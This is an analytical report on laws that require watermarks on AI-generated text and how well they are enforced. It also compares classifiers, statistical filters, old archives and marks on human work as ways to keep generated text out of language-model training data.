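The best evidence comes from comparing OpenAI's practice inside and outside the EU. OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text by default where the law requires it and leaves the text unmarked elsewhere, although its watermark, models and concerns about users are the same in both places. Better technology or a change in its managers' attitudes would have changed its practice everywhere. The legal duty therefore made OpenAI mark text in the EU but did not lead it to do so elsewhere.

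A second, weaker comparison is between China and the United States. Two months after China's rules took effect, all three Chinese developers in the Institute's review had text marks, compared with one in five American developers, who had no such rule. Chinese companies may differ from American ones in other ways, and a visible label is much easier to add than a watermark.

In Anthropic's case, by contrast, a European law has led to watermarking worldwide, including in text that Claude writes for people in Brazil and Japan. Anthropic says it will keep evaluating other approaches, so this extra coverage may end.

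The law may also have worked partly by reducing each company's risk of losing users over marking, since a user who dislikes watermarks has fewer alternatives when the main rivals have all signed the same code. In its announcement, Anthropic emphasizes that other major developers have signed and will add watermarks of their own. If this explanation is right, even a law that nobody enforced could get more text marked for a while, because each company would expect the others to comply.

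Companies would lose that expectation if they saw others ignore the duty without consequence, as villagers in the Colombian firewood experiment did once they learned how rarely anyone paid a fine.

### Checking the text

Enforcement has had little time to show results. The duty covered only new systems until 2 December 2026, and many of the most-used models were released before August. The interoperability deadline has not yet passed. China's rules have been in force for longer, but the visible labels they require are much easier to check.

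Text watermarks are difficult for outsiders to check because the company usually holds the only detector. But under the Code, if the authorities make a reasoned request, signatories must give them their compliance documents and access to their marking and detection systems. The authorities can use the detectors without any limit on volume.

An authority could therefore open an ordinary account, ask the chatbot for 20 essays and send them to the company's detector along with 20 essays that people wrote before 2022. Rijo reports that in OpenAI's own tests on psychology texts, its detector found about 95% of marked passages of 400 tokens at a target false alarm rate of 1%. At those rates, if the company marks its text, the detector should flag about 19 of the 20 generated essays and probably none of the others. If it doesn't, the detector should flag almost none of the 40 essays. The human essays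 would expose a detector that flags everything.

Such a test costs almost nothing, and rivals and corpus builders cannot run it without access to the detector. A company might cheat by recognising the regulator's account, much as Volkswagen's cars recognised emissions tests, but the regulator can use accounts that don't carry its name. Finding everyone who has to comply is harder. The 2025 audit of image generators found the fewest marks among small apps, of which there are thousands. Their possible fines are also small. If a start-up whose fine could not exceed €60,000 had a 1-in-16 chance of an inspection, its expected fine would be at most €3,750, which may be less than the cost of adding a watermark and running a free detector.

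Small apps that use a large company's model can avoid most of that cost, because the model's developer can supply both the mark and the detector. Whether they mark their text depends on the default. In the 2025 audit, only 3 of 15 services that called a named company's image model marked their images consistently. OpenAI's text watermark for software developers is off by default, so the same could easily happen with text. Forgetting to turn it on breaks the law for a provider in the EU, but not for one that serves only Americans.

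### What the laws leave open for training data

These laws are meant to reduce deception. The European Commission (2026) said the transparency rules should help people recognise AI and reduce the risk of deception and manipulation. The Code's opening recitals add misinformation, fraud and impersonation, but neither source lists clean training data as an aim. A detector that lets approved experts check one text at a time is reasonable if the aim is to help a reader who wonders about a suspicious article, but it is poorly suited to a corpus builder with billions of pages to check.

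The Code partly meets that need, apparently by accident. Independent researchers and research institutions must get free access with no limit on the number of requests. Signatories must delete submitted content as soon as the check is finished and may not use it for other purposes, which would ease the worry that builders reveal their corpora to competitors by submitting them. A university building an open corpus could try to use these rules. But companies may impose access controls and require a legitimate need, and nobody has established whether cleaning a training set counts as one. Commercial developers have no guaranteed access to text detectors.

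One permitted way to meet the February 2027 deadline is a shared detector, which would have to be open to any signatory. If it covered text, developers who mark their own output could use it to read one another's marks. But the Code does not require signatories to choose this option, and they may keep restricting text detection after the deadline.

Several sources of unmarked text also remain:

- **Hosting platforms.** The Code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata. This matters less for text, whose watermark is in the words, than for images and PDFs. Signatories' own systems must try to keep existing metadata on files that users give them, but the Code has no such rule for a text watermark that another company added.
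- **Open-weight models.** The AI Act applies the marking duty to systems released under open-source licences as well as to commercial ones. But it binds providers of systems, and a company that publishes only a model may sign the Code voluntarily. Under the Code, developers of open-source systems need only tell users in the documentation that they should not remove metadata. The Code encourages model developers to build in the watermark, but someone who runs the model on their own computer can usually leave it out, and no authority would know.
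- **Other jurisdictions.** The Act also applies to foreign providers when people use their systems' output in the EU. A web page written in Texas can have readers in Paris, so a broad reading could extend the duty to much of the web. OpenAI's rollout follows the location of the ChatGPT user instead. Until a court or regulator says otherwise, companies have a commercial reason to prefer the narrow reading.
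- **Old text.** The unmarked pages already online will stay that way, and text that people generated with unmarked older models during the transition adds to them.

None of the three laws requires a corpus builder to look for marks or act on them. This omission is less serious than the others because a builder that ignores readable marks mostly harms its own model, whereas a company that leaves its text unmarked harms everyone who trains on the web. Builders therefore have good reason to use the marks if they can, but they lack the ability to read them, and no legal duty so far gives them that ability.

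### Arguments against a mandate

Critics can point to the cost, especially for small companies. Google, which marks its own text, said when it signed the Code that more rules could undermine Europe's competitiveness while the technology was still changing. A watermark costs little to run. Anthropic says that its version adds no tokens, barely affects speed and does not raise prices. But a small company that runs an open model itself must add a watermark, provide a detector, test both and document the results. The Code promises simpler procedures for small firms, but they would still have more work to do than competitors outside the EU.

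Fixed costs of this kind favour large companies, and they may also push small ones towards models with built-in marking. That would help corpus builders, who would have fewer detectors to consult, but it would hurt competition between models.

Privacy depends on what the mark contains. Anthropic's text watermark carries no information about the user. China's rules require the metadata to include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. A user may ask for a version without the visible label, but the provider must then log who received it and keep the log for at least six months. Anyone who can compel the provider to open its records could trace an anonymous post to its writer. Filtering AI text out of training data requires only knowing whether a model wrote it.

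The EU's Code steers away from such records. Logging what a system generates is optional and not sufficient on its own, and a company that keeps a log must record only output and let users control how long the data is kept. Opponents of mandates can fairly reply that a later government could keep the duty to mark but change what the mark must contain.

The best-supported argument is that lawmakers have required a technology that doesn't yet work well enough. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detector found only about 80% of marked passages of 200 tokens, the length at which the Code's duty begins, and that the rate fell to 17% when a quarter of the words were changed. OpenAI also reported substantially lower rates for mathematics. A company can therefore comply with the law while most edited text goes undetected. Because detection is weak, the Code keeps detectors from the public, so only a small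 group can use the marks that the law requires.

Marks can also mislead readers who come to expect a watermark on AI text. They may take unmarked text for human writing, when it may come from a model that adds no watermark or from someone who carefully edited the watermark out. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* argues that press coverage has presented Anthropic's marks as a broad advance in transparency when they are much narrower. A corpus builder who treated everything that passes the filter as human would make the same mistake as those readers, because in the rough calculation above the filter would still miss about two-thirds of new generated text.

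Supporters of a mandate have a reasonable answer to doubts about the technology, since weak detection does less damage when filtering a corpus than when accusing a person. The Code also lets companies replace watermarks with anything that performs at least as well, and the Commission must review the Code at least every two years. OpenAI had years to improve its watermark in private and chose not to release it, so waiting for better technology would probably have further delayed any marking of ChatGPT's text.

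The law does less to address fairness. OpenAI's earlier worry about second-language writers, also reported in BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool*, still applies. The exemption for standard editing does not protect these writers if a model rewrites their sentences thoroughly enough to leave a strong mark, and the law gives them no way to show that the ideas were their own.

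## Can training data be kept usable without marks?

If AI developers don't mark their output, corpus builders can still run a classifier over a crawl to detect generated text, or use only sources that probably contain little of it. The better these methods work, the less corpus builders need marks.

### How well classifiers work

Classifiers come in two main kinds. A supervised classifier, such as the Pangram models, learns from texts labelled as human or generated. A zero-shot classifier, such as Binoculars, needs no labelled examples. It uses a language model to calculate how unlikely a text's words are, and a second, closely related model to correct for the difficulty of the subject. A text with a low score is probably generated, because language models tend to pick likely words.

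Visokay and colleagues tested both kinds. The table shows the error rates they found for the Pangram models and, for comparison, those of the marks in the earlier worked example. The last column uses the formula drawn from Kanabar and Gastpar's work to estimate how much of the value of perfect marks a filter would restore if people had written half the corpus.

| Filter | Generated text caught | Human pages wrongly flagged | Part of the loss recovered |
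|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial Pangram 4, English | 87% | 0.01% | 77% |
| Commercial Pangram 4, other languages | 71% | 0.01% | 55% |
| Open Pangram, English-only pages | 72% | 4.5% | 48% |
| Open Pangram, pages mixing English with another language | 72% | 28.5% | 3% |
| Marks, worked example | 43% | none | 28% |

On these figures, a good classifier already works better than marks on English text. Its advantage is probably smaller than they suggest, because the benchmark texts came mostly from models of around 2023, and newer models are harder to recognise. The 0.01% false positive rate is more reliable, since Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022.

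The open model's fourth row matters because a quarter of web pages mix English with another language. About 80% of those pages are still written by people. At that share, filtering with the open model would lower the pages' value from 0.64 to 0.52, because it would delete more than a quarter of the human-written ones.

Most classifiers work poorly on languages other than English. Binoculars detected only 15.1% of generated text in other languages, so the team did not run it on non-English pages. A smaller open Pangram model detected 0.5%. More than half of the non-English pages in the sample were in languages that none of the team's test sets covered, so the error rates for those languages are unknown.

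False alarms also vary with the kind of page. On English-only pages from before 2022, the open Pangram model wrongly flagged 2.2% of pages on .edu domains and 5.2% on .com. Among pages of at least 1,800 characters, it flagged 5.9% and Binoculars flagged 1.3%. Binoculars did worse on short pages, flagging 6.9% of those under 900 characters. The open Pangram model's errors were most common on the best-connected sites, at 7.9%, so a filter based on it would wrongly delete human text most often from some of the web's most useful sources. The errors clustered within domains, which suggests that page templates trigger some of them.

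A builder could delete only the pages that both classifiers flag, since their false alarms are almost unrelated. This rule would have deleted just 0.3% of the pre-2022 pages that contained English, and 58% of the generated English passages in one benchmark. But Binoculars did little better than chance on ordinary web pages, so the combination would catch far less generated text there.

Text that a person and a model wrote together is harder to classify, partly because it has no single right label. In a set of 258 such texts, where models had typically written about three-quarters of the words, the open Pangram model flagged 94% of the texts and Binoculars flagged 34%. The Pangram models also flagged at least a quarter of the texts in which a model had written less than a quarter of the words. A filter that deletes every flagged text also removes whatever the human co-authors contributed.

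Classifying a whole web crawl is expensive but possible. The open Pangram model processed about 30 pages a second. At that speed, a thousand machines could check the 36 billion pages in the earlier FineWeb estimate in two weeks, and no AI company would need to give permission. The more accurate Pangram 4 is priced by the word, and Visokay and colleagues did not use it on their full sample because of the cost.

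### Weighting text by the classifier's confidence

Model builders can use a classifier without deleting everything it flags. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) used a classifier's confidence to decide how often each passage should appear in the training data. They trained a small classifier on human and generated text from ten subject areas. It correctly labelled 95% of similar texts, and 86% when the subjects and the generating model were new to it.

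They then fine-tuned two small language models, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million), on Wikipedia text for ten generations. Each model's continuations of Wikipedia passages became part of the next model's training data. The method drew passages from the pool more often if they were more likely to be human-written, but no passage could appear more than ten times.

They tested three mixtures:

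- equal amounts of human text and text from the latest model
- one-third human text and two-thirds text from the latest model
- one-third human text, one-third from the latest model and one-third from earlier ones

By the last generation, weighted sampling had improved perplexity in every test compared with training on the whole pool. The improvement was 2.4% to 7.4% in the two mixtures that were one-third human and 1.5% to 4.5% in the equal mixture, apart from one GPT-2 test where it reached 26%. Other measures were less consistent. For example, GPT-2's passages became more similar to one another when it chose words with no restriction on rare ones.

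When the pool held equal amounts of human and generated text, weighted sampling even beat a perfect filter that kept only the human passages. Perhaps some of the generated text was useful. The result may also reflect the amount of training, because weighted sampling drew three times as many passages as the human half contained, or 1.5 for every passage in the pool.

Drayson and colleagues also found that how a model chooses words strongly affects how fast its successors get worse. When SmolLM2 trained only on its predecessor's output and always picked the most likely word, its perplexity rose from 13 to 90. When it drew words at random from its own probabilities, its perplexity rose only to 15. Much of the steep decline in the *Nature* experiment may therefore come from its use of beam search.

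These experiments used only small models and fine-tuning, and the human text was always the same Wikipedia collection. On the web, the classifier would make more errors on text from unfamiliar models and in unfamiliar languages. Weighting limits the damage from each error because a wrongly flagged page can still appear in the data.

### Filters that use only text statistics

Some filters look for the symptoms of collapse without trying to establish who wrote a text. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, measured how much each document repeats itself. The method goes through the words one by one and, at each word, finds the shortest run of words starting there that has not appeared earlier in the document. If Λ is the length of that run and the document has n words, the score is

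H = n log₂ n / (sum of all Λ).

For example, in "the cat sat, the cat ran", the shortest new run starting at the second "the" is three words long ("the cat ran"), and the shortest starting at the second "cat" is two ("cat ran"). The other four runs have length 1, so the lengths sum to 9 and the score is 1.7. In "the cat sat, a dog ran", every run has length 1 and the score is 2.6. Scoring a 1,500-word document takes less than a hundredth of a second on an ordinary processor.

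Mitchell fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, for six generations. In each generation, the model wrote 80 documents and trained on 40 of them. When Mitchell picked the 40 with the highest scores instead of a random 40, the final model used 42% more distinct three-word phrases and a 30% larger vocabulary. Picking the documents whose words the model was least certain about gave no significant benefit on these measures. Picking the documents that an ordinary compression program could shrink the least gave 17% more distinct phrases, a smaller benefit than picking by score.

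The gain in variety did not improve reasoning. Accuracy on a common-sense test fell from 73% to about 65% with or without the filter, and scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics hardly differed. All the documents were generated, so the experiment does not show whether the filter can separate human text from generated text, and it has no obvious way to do so. It would accept a varied chatbot article and might reject a lawyer's repetitive contract. The score is also too high for short texts, which makes it awkward to use on web pages of different lengths.

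SynthSentry, the method that Myakala and colleagues tested by deleting suspicious text, rates whole sections of a corpus as more suspicious the more they differ from text written before generative AI. It measures the difference with three statistics: how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly phrases become rare, and how much three small language models' estimates of the text's predictability vary.

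In a test on artificial mixtures, the combined score ranked corpora by their share of generated text almost perfectly, but vocabulary alone did slightly better. The generated text there consisted of crude, repetitive templates with an unusually narrow vocabulary. Fluent generated text would be harder to recognise. In the deletion test described earlier, accuracy held when the team removed up to 60% of the text but fell when it removed 75%.

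The method is also slow. Without graphics processors, the team needed between 3,700 and 7,000 processor-hours per billion tokens. At that rate, 36 trillion tokens would take 100,000 processor cores two to three and a half months. Graphics processors would cut this considerably, and the team found a shortcut that saves about 62%. The false alarm tests left out writing by non-native speakers, which may also have a narrower vocabulary.

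### A platform that checks what it receives

The music streaming service Deezer identifies generated music itself instead of relying on uploaders to label it. Its software looks for signatures that music generators leave in the audio. It recognises the output of the most widely used generators, including Suno and Udio, and the company can add others once it has examples of their output.

Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that the service receives nearly 90,000 fully generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. Its detection software found over 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026. Deezer labels these tracks, keeps them out of its recommendations and plans to let users hide them from search results by the end of 2026. In a survey for the company, 97% of people failed to tell two generated songs from a real one.

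Deezer has its own reasons to check for generated tracks. They account for only 1% to 3% of streams, but up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, and Deezer excludes manipulated streams from royalty payments. Detection doesn't require uploaders to cooperate, and free-riding is not a problem because Deezer both pays for the detection and benefits from it. In November, Deezer (2026) reported that 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined in October already had a fully generated track in their playlists. Many had come from other streaming platforms, so generated tracks had reached listeners on those platforms too.

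The figures have two weaknesses. Deezer sells its detection technology to other companies, and its announcement gives no error rates. The labels also cover only fully generated tracks, although 80% of people in its latest survey wanted labels on AI-assisted music too.

Every track on Deezer passes through one company's systems, but no single company controls what is published on the web. The closest substitute would be for an archive such as Common Crawl to run a classifier once and publish the scores. Visokay and colleagues plan to release their scores, but only for a sample of about 5 million pages.

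### Old archives and trusted sources

The simplest way to avoid generated text is to use text from before late 2022. The 2 flags in 20,100 pages suggest that almost none of it was generated. There is also plenty of it. If the 30 Common Crawl snapshots from January 2019 to December 2021 were of average size, they hold about 48 billion captures with a reasonable amount of text, though many are repeat visits to the same page.

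*Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, by Burden, Chiodo and other lawyers and AI researchers, compares this text to steel made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945, which makers of sensitive instruments prize because it is less radioactive than later steel. The paper warns that date stamps on web pages are unreliable because people can easily change them. An archive avoids this problem because it records when its crawler saved each page.

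Old archives add no recent knowledge, however. They also contain pages from sites whose owners have since asked AI crawlers to stay away, so using those pages may go against the owners' current wishes.

Builders who need recent text can favour sites that publish little generated text, such as the best-connected ones, where it appeared on 11.6% of pages in August 2026. But those sites hold only 2.7% of pages. Under the rule that a batch is worth its size times the square of its human-written share, a corpus from these sites alone would have less than 4% of the value of an unfiltered crawl. The rule counts every page equally, though an encyclopedia article is probably worth more than a shop's product description. Still, such a corpus would leave out local clubs and small businesses, which are the only source for many obscure facts.

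Licensed collections, such as a newspaper's archive, offer recent text from a publisher who can promise that people wrote it, but that promise needs checking. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025, which found signs of AI use in about 9%, mostly at small local outlets. According to the audit's title, newspapers rarely disclose this use. A licence could require disclosure, but the builder would still need a classifier to check it.

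### Who gets to use human text

Burden and colleagues argue that text from before 2022 gives established companies an advantage that newcomers cannot buy. The argument is only partly convincing for the public web, since anyone can download old Common Crawl snapshots. It is stronger for private data, because companies that ran email, messaging or photo storage services before 2022 hold large amounts of human work that nobody else can collect.

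In Europe, a newcomer could try to use competition law to get access to such data. It would have to show that the holder dominates its market, that refusing access hinders competition, and that the refusal has no good justification, such as privacy or trade secrets. Burden and colleagues think that few cases would succeed and that those that did would take years. In 2021, Germany passed a rule tailored to data access, but it has not yet proved effective.

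They therefore propose requiring holders of large clean datasets to give access to anyone who could demonstrate a need, at a price based on reasonable costs. Alternatively, a trusted body such as an international organisation could hold the datasets and collect a royalty whenever someone trained on them. Non-commercial researchers might pay nothing, and some of the money could go to those who contributed the data. For sensitive material, developers could use federated learning, which trains a model where the data are stored, so nobody has to hand over a copy.

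These proposals would spread the benefit of old data more fairly, but they would not increase the supply of new human text. They would also reach furthest into email and private messages, whose writers never meant to publish them. Their proponents do not expect international coordination soon. They argue for urgency because of the danger of model collapse, but the experiments so far suggest a slower and milder harm than they describe.

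### Marking human work instead

New human text could carry a mark of its own. Some cameras already sign photographs as they take them, using the same kind of cryptographic record as other signed metadata. The signature proves that a particular device recorded the image, but the photographer may have pointed the camera at a screen.

No device can record the origin of a text as a camera can for a photo. A word processor could record keystrokes, but a person can retype a chatbot's answer. The practical alternative is for a publisher to verify an author's identity and have the author sign a statement that they wrote the work. The signature proves who made the statement and puts their reputation at stake, but it doesn't prove that the statement is true. It is also little use to people who need to write anonymously.

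If builders looked for marks on human work and assumed nothing about unmarked pages, the cost of marking would fall on writers and publishers instead of AI developers. Writers and publishers would have a reason to mark if builders paid more for marked work or readers preferred it. A publisher who spends 3 on signing articles and can then sell them for 5 more comes out ahead whatever others do, unlike a developer in the five-developer game.

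Marks on human writing would also help more than marks on generated text once people write only a small share of the web. The table applies the rule (size times squared human share) to three situations and shows how much of the value of perfect marks each would restore. It assumes the builder keeps both marked and unmarked pages and weights each group suitably.

| Human share of the corpus | Half of generated text marked | Half of human text marked | A tenth of human text marked |
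|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 43% | 20% | 3% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 33% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 43% | 8% |
| 0.10 | 9% | 47% | 9% |

In the last row, marking one-tenth of the human text helps as much as marking half of the generated text. Each marked human page is useful no matter how many unmarked pages surround it.

The weakness of human marks is forgery, since many publishers would put them on generated pages if the marks brought in money. The fraud on Deezer shows that people will generate content in bulk when each item can earn a little. Suppose half of the human text in the last row is marked, but one generated page in twenty carries a false human mark. Nearly half of the marked pages would then be generated, and the benefit would fall from 47% to 21%.

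Many writers would have no reason to take part. A hobbyist with a page about old radios may never hear of the scheme, and an author who objects to AI training would not want to advertise a page to crawlers. Builders who used only marked work would lose these people's text, which is another reason to keep unmarked pages at a low weight.

### Which text each method catches

The substitutes and the marks on generated text fail on different material, so they can partly make up for each other.

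| Method | Generated text it excludes that marks miss | Generated text it misses that a mark could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Output of open-weight models, and unmarked pages already online | Text that closely resembles human writing, and much text outside English |
| Text entropy filter | Repetitive text from any model | Varied, well-written text |
| SynthSentry | Sections of a corpus with unusual statistics | A few generated pages in a mostly human section |
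| Deezer's detection | Unmarked tracks from generators it recognises | Tracks from unfamiliar generators |
| Archives from before late 2022 | Everything that came later | Almost none, but they also exclude all recent human text |
| Human marks | Everything without a false human mark | Generated text that someone signs as their own |

Watermarks should stay useful for longer than classifiers, because developers have good commercial reasons to make their models write more like people, which would weaken classifiers but not watermarks.

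Today marks would add most where classifiers are weakest. With access to the detectors of the three developers that mark their text, a builder could catch roughly 35% of new generated text. If this rate were the same in every language and the two methods made unrelated mistakes, using these detectors alongside the open Pangram model would raise the share caught from 72% to 82% in English, and from 36% to 59% in other languages. The real gain would be somewhat smaller, because heavy editing weakens both a watermark and the traces of a model's style.
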